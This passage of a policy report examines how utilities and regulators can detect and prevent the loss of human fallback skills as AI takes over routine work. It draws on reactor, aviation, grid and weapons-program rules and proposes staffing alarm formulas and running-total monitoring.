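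| US advice on hand-flying, 2013 | Nothing | No one | None | None |
| Knowledge-loss scores | How soon a post's holder will leave, and how hard the knowledge is to replace | The employer, usually yearly | 20 points out of 25 | A replacement plan with dates |
| North American grid restoration | Attendance at drills; whether certain generators start | Grid operators; two regional drills a year, generator tests every three years | No pass mark for people | Penalties for skipping the training or test |
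| US Stockpile Responsiveness Program | No fixed measure | The weapons agency | None | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence of human overseers, by no set method | The organisation using the AI, at no set interval | "Necessary" competence | Fines |

### Reactor operators

Operators of American power reactors need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and they have to keep doing the job to use it. As of August 2026, *Subpart F—Licenses* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires them to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter, a total of 56 or 60 hours. A full-time employee works about 520 hours a quarter, so an operator could spend nearly nine-tenths of that time in an office or classroom and still meet the minimum.

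Operators who fall short cannot return to the controls until they have worked 40 hours under a licensed colleague, in the position they will fill. Those hours must include a complete plant tour and all the shift handover procedures. This makes sense for someone who has lost track of the plant's current state, but it would do less for someone who had forgotten how to handle a rare fault.

Exams and practice prepare reactor operators for rare faults and test their response. Every operator goes through a requalification programme of up to two years and must pass a written exam during it and an operating test every year. The standard programme lists 27 exercises. Operators do 12 of them every year, including a reactor startup, a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power. They do the other 15 every two years, including a fault in an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction.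 Operators can use a simulator for exercises they do not perform at the plant, so plants can test how crews respond to an accident without waiting for one to happen.

The rule has some weaknesses. Senior operators get credit for directing an exercise that someone else performs, although directing and performing probably preserve different skills. A plant can replace the list of exercises with its own programme if the NRC approves it. The plant also sets its own exams and tests, though the NRC may ask for copies or give the exam itself.

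Operator licensing is good at catching an operator who is unfit this year, but its records would make a slow decline across operators hard to see. A plant has to keep an operator's answers and test results only until the operator's six-year licence comes up for renewal, so it could discard the scores that would show what the same operator could do ten years earlier. Detecting a gradual loss would also require pooling results from many plants, whose tests may not be equally hard.

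The effect of the US minimum practice requirement for reactor operators on safety is hard to establish. The current rules date from 1987 and cover every power reactor in the country, so there is no comparison group of American operators without the requirement. Comparing safety before and after 1987 is also difficult because plants have since improved their equipment and procedures.

Federal rules do less to protect the skills of maintenance staff than those of operators. A separate NRC rule, section 50.120, requires plants to train their electricians, mechanics and instrument technicians and evaluate whether trainees have mastered the material. It sets no minimum number of repairs and requires no yearly test like the operators'. A technician could go three years without tracing a control fault unaided by software and violate no federal practice requirement.

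Even the rules for operators may change soon. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), a set of NRC slides from February, lists them among the regulations the agency is revising. The revision is part of a broad overhaul required by a presidential order. In *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, Hale (2026) reported in September that the proposal would add flexibility for licensing control-room staff and cut routine reporting and record-keeping. Hale's list of the changes does not mention the shift minimum. The NRC plans to publish the final rule on 31 March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

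The NRC also approved changes in 2026 that reduce safety inspection resources by about 38 percent, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. That figure covers all safety inspections, so the cut to checks on operator training could be larger or smaller. Lighter inspection would matter more for tests that plants set themselves than for a test with a national standard, because plant-set tests need occasional outside review.

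Operators of new types of reactor may be monitored differently. In March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, a licensing framework for advanced reactors. It has a separate section on training, examination and proficiency programmes for "generally licensed" operators, according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile. These operators work under a general licence instead of one that the NRC issues to each person. If plants with such operators become common, employers will hold more of the evidence about operators' skill.

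### Airline pilots

American airlines can only use pilots who have made three takeoffs and three landings within the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they will fly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, as it stood in July 2026, allows pilots to do all of them in an approved simulator. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes this as a routine chore for international relief pilots, who take over for part of a long flight while colleagues rest.

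Pilots who miss the 90-day minimum must make three takeoffs and landings under the supervision of a check pilot. At least one takeoff must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine, and one landing must use instruments in the worst visibility the airline is approved for. The check pilot then certifies that the pilot is proficient, and can require more manoeuvres first. Lapsed pilots therefore face a harder and more informative test than pilots who have kept up the minimum. Current pilots have other checks, but the 90-day rule alone shows only that they have landed three times.

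Compliance with the airline rule on takeoffs and landings doesn't show that a pilot flew them by hand. The rule for smaller carriers, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications*, requires the captain of a passenger flight to have made three takeoffs and landings as "sole manipulator of the flight controls". The airline rule doesn't include those words, so a landing by the autopilot appears to count.

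The three-landing rule also gives pilots little practice at navigating without the computer or recognising failed instruments, the skills that were weakest in the NASA simulator study. A water utility that copied the rule might require each operator to open and close the main valves by hand three times a quarter, but this would not show whether they could work out why a pump had stopped.

### Hand-flying without a count

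In 2013 the FAA noticed an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include more hand-flying in training and on ordinary flights. According to Gan and Gan, a working group of government and industry experts recommended the same later that year. The advice was sound, but neither body set a minimum amount of hand-flying or asked airlines for figures on it.

In 2016, the Transportation Department's Inspector General reported that the FAA still had no process to ensure that pilots who used automation stayed proficient at flying by hand. The agency was also poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand, so it could not have known whether three years of advice had changed how much they did.

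An FAA rule issued in November 2013 gave airlines until March 2019 to start training pilots in simulators on manoeuvres such as slow flight by hand, hand-flying with unreliable airspeed readings, and recovering from an upset, in which the aircraft has pitched or rolled far outside its normal range. The FAA repeated its advice on hand-flying in 2017. In 2022 it published a longer circular on managing the flight path, which recommends that airlines give pilots opportunities to practise hand-flying on ordinary flights.

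The simulator training is the most important of these changes because it is compulsory and includes a failure that pilots rarely encounter. The 2013, 2017 and 2022 documents are advisory, and none of them requires airlines to record how much of each flight their pilots fly by hand. The rules therefore still don't require the measurement that the Inspector General found missing.

Airlines could fairly cheaply measure how much their pilots fly by hand. The flight recorders on modern airliners log whether the autopilot is engaged, so an airline can calculate the minutes of hand-flying on each flight. The main difficulty is trust. The voluntary programmes in which American airlines analyse routine flight data remove pilots' names, because pilots would be reluctant to cooperate if the data could be used in a disciplinary hearing. Without names, an airline can still compare short-haul crews with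 long-haul crews, where the largest differences are likely to be. But a captain who has not hand-flown an approach for a year would go unnoticed unless the airline also let pilots see their own totals in private.

A power company that tracks technicians' practice through its AI tool's logs has a similar choice between recording team totals and naming individuals. Team totals might be enough to show that practice is falling, while naming individuals would give technicians a reason to work around the log.

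### Scoring the knowledge that will leave

The Tennessee Valley Authority, an electricity company owned by the US government, developed a method for deciding which staff departures to worry about. The International Atomic Energy Agency shared it with other nuclear organisations in a 2006 guide, *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations*. Managers give each post up to five points for how soon its holder is likely to leave and up to five for how hard the knowledge would be to replace, then multiply the two scores.

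| Points | When the holder is likely to leave | The knowledge in the post |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This financial year or next | Critical, specific to the site and undocumented; three to five years to learn, with no replacement ready |
| 4 | In the third financial year | Critical, but with some documents or a few people elsewhere who share it; two to four years |
| 3 | In the fourth | Important, with documents or colleagues who share it; one to two years |
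| 2 | In the fifth | Covered by current procedures; under a year |
| 1 | In the sixth or later | Common; an outside recruit needs little training |

The departure date comes from employees' own plans or, if those are unknown, from their age and length of service. A score of 20 or 25 calls for immediate action, including a replacement plan with due dates. A score of 16 calls for a staffing plan. For scores from 10 to 15, managers should start thinking about how to fill the post. Below 10, they only need to note it.

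Suppose only one technician at a water plant can reprogram its oldest controller. The technician learned this by trial and error and wrote nothing down, and a successor would need four years to learn it, so the knowledge factor is five. If the technician expects to retire in the third financial year, the retirement factor is four. The score is then 4 × 5 = 20, which means the plant has to act at once.

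However, it is already too late, because the technician will stay for three more years at most and the successor needs four to become competent. A year earlier the score was 3 × 5 = 15, which called only for thinking ahead, although the plant would have needed to start training someone that week. The weakness is that multiplying the factors doesn't compare the time left with the time needed to reach competence.

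The same score can also describe different problems. An employee who follows standard procedures and leaves next month scores 10 (5 × 2), and so does an irreplaceable specialist who leaves in the fifth year (2 × 5). The employer can fill the first post by advertising it, but needs to start training the specialist's successor almost immediately.

Scoring posts one at a time can also hide the loss of a skill, because a post scores lower when a colleague shares the knowledge. Suppose only two technicians can restart the plant by hand, and both expect to retire in the third year. Because they share the ability, a manager might reasonably give each post four points for knowledge and arrive at 16. Neither post reaches the level for immediate action, yet the plant is about to lose the ability. Scoring the task instead, using the date when the last qualified person will leave, would solve this.

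The method also assumes that the holder still has the knowledge. A technician who has spent five years approving an AI tool's diagnoses would get the same score as one who made them unaided. Documentation could make the error worse. If the company loads its old fault reports into a search tool, a manager might lower the knowledge score from five to three because "documents exist", though the reports may not contain what the technician knows.

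The method's spread beyond TVA is evidence that it is inexpensive and practical. Showing that it prevents losses would require comparing companies that used it with similar ones that did not. Its main advantage is that a manager can do it with a spreadsheet in a few days, and it requires someone to record the name of any employee who is the only one who understands a piece of equipment, such as a controller.

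### Restoring a grid, and running a water plant by hand

A region-wide blackout leaves power stations without the electricity they need to start. Operators then have to perform a black start, using generators that can start on their own, often hydroelectric plants or small gas turbines, to bring up the others. Few control-room staff ever do this for real, so they practise it.

Two standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), EOP-005-3 and EOP-006-3, have set the rules for restoring the grid after a blackout since 2019. Each region's coordinator must hold two restoration drills, exercises or simulations a year. At least once every two years, it must invite each transmission operator in its restoration plan and each generating company with a role in such a plan. Owners of black-start generators must test at least once every three years whether they start without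 outside power. NERC and its regional bodies can fine companies that do not comply.

Field crews who would have to do unusual switching work during a restoration need two hours of training every two years, while a reactor operator has to work at least 448 hours on shift over the same period. The comparison is a little unfair because field crews also switch equipment in their ordinary work, but the two hours cover only the tasks they do not normally do.

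The standards measure performance for machines but only attendance for people. A control-room operator meets the requirement by taking part in a drill, even if the simulated restoration goes badly. Organisers often review what went wrong, which is valuable, but they have no score to compare with one from two years earlier.

Even the machine tests have proved a poor guide to a real emergency. In February 2021 a winter storm brought the Texas grid close to total collapse. Federal regulators and NERC later reported that 82 percent of the 28 black-start generators in the area had broken down, run below capacity or failed to start at some point during the storm. An ordinary test on a mild day could not have predicted these failures, because the cold that threatened the grid also disabled the generators meant to restart it.

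Restoring power after a real blackout is the best test of whether operators can still do it, but it is hard to know how much the drills helped. Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 and had their transmission grids working again in about 16 hours. They used hydroelectric plants that could start without outside power, and Spain also drew power from France and Morocco. That help made the job easier than a true black start, and it would not have been available if the neighbours had lost power too.

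In a 2017 review, *Planning Restoration Absent SCADA or EMS*, federal regulators and NERC asked a group of utilities whether they could restore the grid without the systems that monitor and control it remotely. The utilities expected to manage, but more slowly and with more people in the field. The review recommended including the scenario in restoration training. The utilities were estimating their own ability, and the pilots who rated their own flying too highly are a reason to test such estimates in a drill without the control systems.

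Water plants face lighter requirements. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, write an emergency response plan and review both every five years, but it doesn't require them to rehearse the plan. Braham's system is too small to be covered.

In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, the Environmental Protection Agency and the energy department published *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, which urges operators of critical infrastructure to practise and maintain the ability to run their systems by hand, and to test their backups and standby systems routinely. The agencies leave each operator to decide how often to practise and how well people should do, and do not ask for a report of the results.

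That puts the guidance in the same position as the FAA's 2013 advice on hand-flying. Many utilities may follow it, and some, like Minot, were reading gauges by hand before anyone told them to. But a state official who wanted to know how many water plants had run without their control systems in the past year would have to call them. The state could find out with very little effort by adding a yes-or-no question, with the date and duration of the last manual run, to a form that utilities already send it.

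### Keeping weapons designers in practice

The trouble with Fogbank came from an ability that had gone unused. Congress addressed that problem in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2016, which created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program. The law requires the weapons agency, NNSA, to "continually exercise" the abilities needed to design, certify, produce and deploy nuclear weapons. NNSA must also pass on knowledge and direct experience from one generation of designers and engineers to the next, and shorten the time from design to production.

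RAND's submarine study also favoured giving designers real work between projects. Unlike the minimum practice requirement for reactor operators, the program exercises a whole organisation and covers design as well as production. It does not require individual designers to complete a set number of projects to stay qualified.

Its main weakness as a monitoring regime is that the law sets goals but specifies neither a maximum number of years that an ability may go unused nor a result that would count as a failure. The program's coverage may also be too narrow. In the early 2020s it received tens of millions of dollars a year, less than half of one percent of what the agency spent on weapons. That can pay for some design studies and prototypes, but hardly for regular test batches of every unusual material. Fogbank was one material made at one plant, and a program that exercised only the best-known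 steps could have missed it.

A recent experiment gives some idea of what reviving an unused ability involves. In September 2025 Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, used a proton beam to take a rapid series of images of plutonium under explosive force. Its proton facility had last done this in 2007, according to an issue of the laboratory's magazine about preserving knowledge (Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026)). One of the two lead scientists had worked on the new series since 2016, so preparation took about nine years. Much of that time probably went on building and approving the equipment, and the magazine does not attribute the delay to lost skill. But an organisation that assumes it could resume such work within a year or two would take a considerable risk.

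Los Alamos also draws on records from the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, now closed, which made thousands of plutonium cores for weapons and documented every process in detail. An AI tool called Terrier lets researchers search more than two million documents. The laboratory estimates that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue these and the rest of the archive.

Terrier's developers began by interviewing weapons experts to map the important concepts and the links between them. They later used language models to extract keywords and summaries from the documents, with experts reviewing the results. This is much faster, as Los Alamos National Laboratory says, but the models can't find knowledge that experts never wrote down, which an interview can bring out. Neither method would have revealed the role of the impurity in Fogbank, so having a search tool would be a poor reason to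 reduce practical work.

### What the European AI law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output and decide to override it. They should also be aware that they may tend to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

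The high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Software that controls pressure in a water main would probably qualify, but a tool that searches old fault reports or plans next week's outages may well not, even if staff gradually stop doing that work themselves. The law therefore covers AI whose failure could cause immediate harm more clearly than AI that slowly deprives staff of practice.

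An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, including these duties, to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Organisations that break Article 26 will risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers keep their competence once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they could still cope when part of the automation is unavailable. Overriding an AI's diagnosis takes nearly the same knowledge as making one. Someone who can no longer tell a failing bearing from a sound one has no grounds for disagreeing with the software, even if the company has authorized them to override it.

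One reason to leave the method open is that the Act covers hiring, credit scoring and border control as well as water plants, and a quarterly minimum of shifts would make no sense for most of them. Industry regulators are better placed to set minimum practice requirements, as the NRC and FAA have done. Detailed rules would also need frequent updates, because the tools change every few months. But leaving the method open works only if the industry regulator sets a standard, and for water plants in the United States, at least, federal law requires only a written plan.

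A water company could satisfy Article 26 when it takes effect in 2027 by naming as overseer a technician who has run the plant by hand for 20 years. By 2035, the same overseer could have spent eight years watching the AI do the work. The duty to use competent people would still apply, and an inspector could object if the technician had lost the skill. But neither article requires the company to have tested the technician since 2027, so the inspector might have no evidence of whether the technician could still run the plant.

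## Setting an alarm that leaves time to rebuild

An inspector who had that technician's yearly test results would still need to know how low a score is too low. The threshold depends on how long the skill takes to rebuild, since an alarm is useful only if it leaves at least that much time. But no utility can watch every skill this closely, so it first has to decide which ones it can accept losing.

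### The case for letting a skill go

AI may do the work better. Suppose diagnostic software finds the right cause of 95 percent of pump faults and a technician working alone finds 80 percent. For every hundred faults the technician diagnoses for practice, the utility then gets 15 more wrong diagnoses. *Managing the Human Fallback* starts from this kind of loss. When a worker is less skilled than the AI, practice lowers output today, and its only benefit is future skill. The more reliable the AI is, the less often anyone needs that skill, and if the technician leaves, some of the benefit goes to another employer.

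AI may also help preserve knowledge. Search tools like the one at Los Alamos make old records easier to use, and software can generate faults for trainees to practise on. Gan and Gan point out that an organisation can keep a skill without the routine work that used to teach it. They cite a review of medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did.

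Practice also costs money. Schank and colleagues estimated that the US Navy would have to spend $30 million to $35 million a year to keep enough submarine designers at one research centre, Carderock, through a gap in design work. The Navy would also have had to find useful work for them. They could have improved the existing submarine or designed boats that nobody would build, but the researchers doubted that even doing both would preserve skills as well as designing a real new class. Technicians who practise only on simulated faults may also keep their skills less well than those who repair real ones.

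The main reply is that one fault can disable the AI at many sites at once. Suppose 30 utilities use the same tool and it is down 1 percent of the time. If the outages happen at different times, a utility in trouble can borrow technicians from its neighbours. If a bad software update takes the tool down everywhere on the same day, no utility has technicians to spare, even though the tool's average uptime is the same. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) argues that AI systems tend to fail together under unfamiliar or hostile conditions, and that people add protection that does not share the fault. The AI also depends on power and networks, so a tool that helps restore the grid may be unavailable in a blackout.

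This is a strong argument for keeping the skills people would need during such an event, but a weak one for keeping other skills. Gan and Gan note that the reserve of human skill can be small or even zero if a second checking system would still work, or the organisation can safely delay the decision or suspend the service.

### Choosing what to watch

For each task, a utility can work out how long the town could go without it if the AI and the network were down, and what could replace the missing skill in that time. If a substitute would arrive before serious harm began, the utility can let the skill lapse. Otherwise it needs a reserve of people with the skill, and the time it takes to train someone determines how early the alarm must sound. The entries below are invented examples for a town whose water tower holds a two-day supply.

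| Task | How long the town can wait | Substitute with the AI and network down | Time to train someone | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the plant by hand | Two days | None, as shared contractors would be busy elsewhere | Four years | Keep a reserve and track trainees |
| Trace a fault in a control circuit | Weeks, if crews can run the plant by hand | Manual operation | Four years | Keep a smaller reserve, perhaps shared with neighbours |
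| Reprogram the oldest controller | Two days once it fails | A newer controller, if the utility installs it beforehand | Four years | Replace the controller |
| Plan next month's maintenance | Weeks | Last year's plan on paper | Months | Let the skill go and print the plan |

A substitute has to keep working after the event that disables the AI. A second diagnostic model from another supplier is a poor substitute if it runs in the same data centre or relies on the same faulty manual.

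The US Defense Department has tried a similar approach on its suppliers. *Identifying and Mitigating Industrial Base Risk for the DoD* (Sleeper, Warner and Starns, 2014) describes ten pilot assessments from 2013. Experts rated each capability from 1 to 5 on how hard it would be to replace and how likely the department was to lose it. The riskiest capabilities then went to a review of whether they needed immediate action, further analysis or continued observation. The department originally asked experts about the cost of restoring a lost capability, but later asked about the time needed because that was what they had been rating in practice.

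Rodríguez Arias and colleagues, who work at an AI lab of the bank Santander, propose a more formal test for deciding whether to automate a role. One of its scores, from 0 to 1, measures the risk of losing tacit knowledge:

*risk = 0.4 × (1 − how far people can write the knowledge down) + 0.3 × how irreversible the loss is + 0.3 × how critical the role is*

The employer keeps the human role if the score is 0.70 or higher. A weighted sum like this can miss the cases that matter most for maintenance. A manual restart with the highest scores for criticality and irreversibility, but with a complete written procedure, would score 0.6, so the employer would not keep the human role under this rule. The paper's example of a loan-approval role with no manual fallback scores about 0.61 on a separate measure of resilience and passes that check. A later check on the average of all the scores might catch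 such roles, but its remedy is to have the AI do the work while a person supervises, which gives that person little practice.

The weights are expert judgements made for banking, and the researchers expect other industries to choose their own. For water and power, separate conditions would be safer than a sum, because a sum would let good paperwork offset a two-day limit.

The test usefully looks ahead by assuming that the tacit-knowledge score rises by 0.03 a year, so a role that scores 0.62 today would pass 0.70 in three years and need a review by then. But it also assumes that the resilience risk falls by 0.02 a year as AI becomes more reliable. On Bainbridge's account, the risk could rise instead, because people get less practice with a machine that seldom fails.

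### How high to set the alarm

Suppose a utility must always have at least *K* people who can do a task, and its retention rate is *r*. If nobody new qualifies until *L* years after the alarm, the people on hand have to last through the year of the alarm and the *L* − 1 years after it. By then only a share *r* to the power *L* − 1 of them will be left, so the utility needs

*people on hand when the alarm sounds ≥ K / r^(L − 1)*

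Gan and Gan give an example with a minimum of 1, a retention rate of 90 percent and four years before anyone new counts. A utility that starts with exactly 1 falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before new people count. To stay at or above the minimum, it needs to start with 1 / 0.729 = 1.372.

They conclude that "a promise to retrain is not a reserve." Training that begins on the day the AI fails doesn't help with the decisions people have to make in the next four years. A company's training budget pays for staff it could have later. The level can be lower if trainees are already on the way, if the company can hire experienced people quickly, or if working by hand during the emergency restores some skill. A short emergency also needs a smaller reserve, though nobody knows in advance how long one will last.

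The next table applies the formula to other rates and delays. Each figure is the number of people to have on hand for every one the utility needs.

| Share of capacity kept each year | 2 years until help | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.59 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 1.37 | 1.69 | 2.58 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.95 | 3.05 | 7.45 |

A buffer of extra staff is affordable when skill fades slowly or training is short. For a skill that takes ten years to learn and fades by 20 percent a year, no employer would keep seven people for each one it needs, so the only realistic protection is to recruit continuously. Faster training also saves money by shrinking the buffer. With 90 percent of skill retained each year, cutting the delay from four years to two reduces the buffer from 37 percent to 11 percent.

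### The forty-person utility again

The forty-person utility cut its intake from four recruits a year to one, loses 10 percent of its qualified staff a year, and needs four years to train each recruit. Suppose that running its plants by hand takes six people on each of two daily shifts, plus an equal number to relieve them, for a minimum of 24 qualified staff.

The count falls below the minimum of 24 in year 12, to 22.9. To prevent this, the utility has to restore its intake to four by year 8, because those recruits qualify in year 12 and bring the count to 25.9. When the managers make that decision, the last year-end count is still about 32, a third more than the minimum.

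An alarm set at 24 would sound at the end of year 12, at least four years before any new recruits could qualify. If they joined in year 13, the count would fall to a low of about 18 in year 16, and the utility would end seven years in a row below its minimum.

The formula gives an alarm level of 24 × 1.372, or about 33. That alarm sounds at the end of year 7, just in time, but leaves no room for slow hiring. If approving and filling the posts takes a year, the delay is five years and the level rises to 36.6. The alarm then sounds at the end of year 6. Keeping 33 people instead of 24 takes few extra recruits, 3.3 a year rather than 2.4 at a 10 percent yearly loss.

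However, any alarm based on headcount would fail in two situations. If the utility had stopped recruiting in year 1, it would have had to restart by year 5, when the last count still showed 40. If staff also lost 5 percent of their skill a year through disuse, as in the lower row of the earlier table, the utility would have to restore its intake by year 4 to keep the equivalent of 24 fully skilled people, and the headcount would still be 40 then. The utility needs a measure that changes before headcount does.

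### A running total of missing recruits

The number of recruits changes first, but it varies by chance. If recruits arrive independently at an average of four a year, one or none will arrive in 9 percent of ordinary years. An alarm that went off in all those years would go off falsely about once every 11 years, and managers would probably start to ignore it after a few false alarms.

A running total solves most of this problem. Statisticians call it a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, and use it to catch small, lasting changes. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* (2021), a help page for statistical software, recommends it for gradual drift, and ISO's *Control charts*, an international standard, covers versions for counts of events. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied a related method retrospectively to the records of older patients of Harold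 Shipman, an English doctor who murdered many of them.

For the utility, the rule could be:

*this year's total = last year's total + 2.5 − recruits this year, or zero if that is negative*

The alarm sounds when the total reaches 3. The 2.5 is halfway between the normal four recruits a year and the worrying level of one, and slightly more than the 2.4 a year that would hold the count at 24. With one recruit a year, the total rises by 1.5 each year (2.5 minus 1) and reaches 3 in year 2, six years before the deadline. The alarm would also sound in year 2 if recruiting had stopped entirely.

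If recruits arrived independently at an average of four a year, the total would reach 3 by chance and set off a false alarm about once in 66 years. The alarm would take about two and a half years to sound if the average dropped to one, and about five years if it dropped to two. The slower response is acceptable because at two recruits a year the headcount would stay above 24 until year 20.

The total never goes below zero, because past recruitment could then delay the alarm. A utility that took on ten people in one year would otherwise build up a credit of 7.5, and could then recruit one person a year for six years without an alarm. The headcount already includes those ten people, so the total doesn't need to carry them forward. If a utility suspects that it was recruiting too few people before it began counting, it can start the total above zero, which JMP calls a head start. If the total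 started at 1.5, a first year with only one recruit would set off the alarm.

Real recruitment is less random than this, because managers decide how many people to hire and may follow a budget freeze with a catch-up. The running total handles a freeze well if the catch-up is quick. If a utility hires nobody one year and eight people the next, the total is 2.5 after the first year and zero after the second. A utility can also keep a running total for practice, such as the hours that technicians spend diagnosing faults without the AI.

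### A closer look, or action

Recruitment and practice hours can give early warning of skill loss, but they measure skill only indirectly. Unaided tests and drills measure it directly, but their results get worse only after some skill is lost. Using both kinds of measure helps, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten of 100 utilities are losing an important skill. An alarm based on practice hours catches nine of the ten, but also goes off at 27 of the 90 that are fine. Only a quarter of the 36 alarms are real, too few to justify an expensive programme at each utility. If all 36 then take an unaided test that catches 80 percent of real losses and wrongly fails 5 percent of the rest, about nine utilities fail, and seven or eight of them have a real loss.

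The early alarm still misses nearly three of the ten real losses. Testing a few randomly chosen utilities each year, regardless of their practice hours, would catch some of these and show how often the alarm misses a loss.

| Signal | What else could explain it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Running total of missing recruits reaches 3 | A hiring freeze that is about to end | Within three months, project the list of qualified people forward over the training period |
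| Practice hours fall by half | Fewer faults, or a new way of recording them | An unaided test within six months |
| Projected count falls below the minimum | A mistake in the retention rate | Recruit now |
| Unaided test score falls below the alarm level | A harder set of cases | Repeat with new cases within a month, then start extra practice |
| A drill fails | An unusual fault on the day | Arrange outside help at once, then retrain and repeat the drill |

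An alarm on recruits should therefore lead to a closer look. If projected staffing falls below the minimum, the utility should act without waiting for a test, because testing the current staff cannot show that there will be too few of them in four years. The Fogbank programme had years of warning, but nobody had to respond, so the utility should also set a deadline for the closer look and start recruiting if it isn't finished by then.

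The alarm formula also applies to test scores. Suppose technicians must find half of all bearing faults without the software while wrongly flagging 5 percent of healthy pumps, and that they lose 15 percent of their trained skill a year. In the units of Gan and Gan's model, the required skill is 2.46. If rebuilding takes four years, the alarm must sound while skill is still at 2.46 / 0.85³, or about 4.0, which corresponds to finding 66 percent of the faults. An alarm set at 50 percent would again be too late. If refresher training restores the skill in two years, the alarm level is 55 percent. Experienced staff who are out of practice probably recover faster than recruits learn, so the utility could set a lower level for them.

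### Ways to defeat the alarm

Once managers know which numbers trigger an alarm, some will find it easier to improve the numbers than the skill. A utility can hire people who are unlikely to finish training, count hours as practice even when technicians look at the AI's answer first, or hold its drill on a calm day with its best crew. Gan and Gan warn that course hours and required clicks do not show that anyone has learned anything.

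The warning system of Rodríguez Arias and colleagues has a loophole of this kind. It warns when the employer has automated 80 percent of the working time in a process, unless a regulator requires human involvement in any of the remaining steps. In their loan example, the AI does 80 percent of the work outright and a person supervises it on the rest, and there is no warning. A water company could satisfy a requirement for human involvement by having one person approve whatever the software recommends.

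Simple precautions would make cheating harder. An outside body can choose the test cases, and the utility can draw the technicians' names on the morning of a drill. Counting trainees only when they pass an unaided test removes the reward for hiring people who drop out. Managers' ratings also need checking. A 2017 guide by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, found a tendency to rate high performers as having unique and critical knowledge, and recommends that the whole management team review the scores. In the Defense Department's pilots, the team recorded the riskier rating when experts could not agree.

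The IAEA also suggests a table that compares how many people are needed for each skill with how many have it. In its example, a unit needs three people for instruments and controls and has none, a gap that a manager would find hard to dispute. But the table may count each person under several skills. If it counts the same two technicians for both electrical work and manual restarts, it will overstate the plant's ability to handle an emergency that requires both.

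Honest operators also have reasons not to report poor results. A utility that reports a failed drill may attract inspectors, lawsuits and questions about its rates. A list of water plants that cannot run by hand would help anyone planning an attack. Technicians may worry about losing their jobs over a poor score. If regulators punish poor results, fewer will be reported, so it makes more sense to penalise a missing report than a bad one. Paying for extra training after a bad score would encourage reporting, but it would also give utilities a reason to score badly. Regulators could weaken that incentive by paying only when a new trainee qualifies.

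### Who could pool the data

A single utility that normally recruits four people a year cannot tell whether a drop to three means anything, because it would recruit three or fewer in 43 percent of normal years. Thirty utilities of that size would together recruit about 120 people a year, and a drop to 90 would happen by chance less than once in a hundred years. Pooling their data also makes it possible to estimate the retention rate, which no small utility can do alone, and to count each shared contractor only once.

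Defense officials found a similar advantage in assessing whole sectors. According to Sleeper and colleagues, sector assessments, such as those of missiles, revealed new risks, while assessments of single weapons programmes turned up little that was new because programme managers already knew their own suppliers. Getting the data was harder, since the experts knew the technology well but had little information on individual firms. Congressional auditors also found in 2008 that the department had no rule on when to report a gap to higher-level offices.

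The problem seems to have lasted. In *Supply Chain Risk Management for Army Air to Ground Missile Acquisition Programs*, Hudgins (2025) used the same method on two American missiles and found the greatest weakness among specialised lower-tier suppliers, which also had the least data available about them. The thesis recommends stronger reporting duties for suppliers and shared data platforms. A water utility could write a similar duty into its contracts, requiring each repair firm to report how many crews it has and how many clients it has promised them to.

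Several bodies could hold the pooled data, but each has a drawback. State drinking-water offices already collect forms from utilities, but they also enforce the rules, which discourages utilities from being frank. A trade association is easier to trust but cannot make anyone take part. The supplier of an AI tool may have the best record of practice in its logs, but it has little commercial reason to reveal that its customers are losing skill. As a reasonable compromise, a trade association or research institute could collect named results in confidence and publish only group figures, such as how many of a state's water systems ran by hand in the past year. Regulators would learn a utility's name only if it had failed twice and had no plan to rebuild.

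The method is already familiar in the nuclear industry. The *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024) from Eskom, the South African electricity company, includes a knowledge-loss matrix like the Tennessee Valley Authority's. Companies that use such a matrix could add up their results by skill, without naming anyone, and see whether they all expected to hire the same few specialists.

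Someone would also have to pay for the response. The Defense Department's sector assessments found risks that cut across programmes, but its budgets were set programme by programme, so officials had to take the results to a senior committee to get funding. The problem would be worse for utilities, because a technician trained at one can leave for another. A levy on all utilities, agreed before any alarm sounds, would spread the cost of training people whom any of them might later hire.
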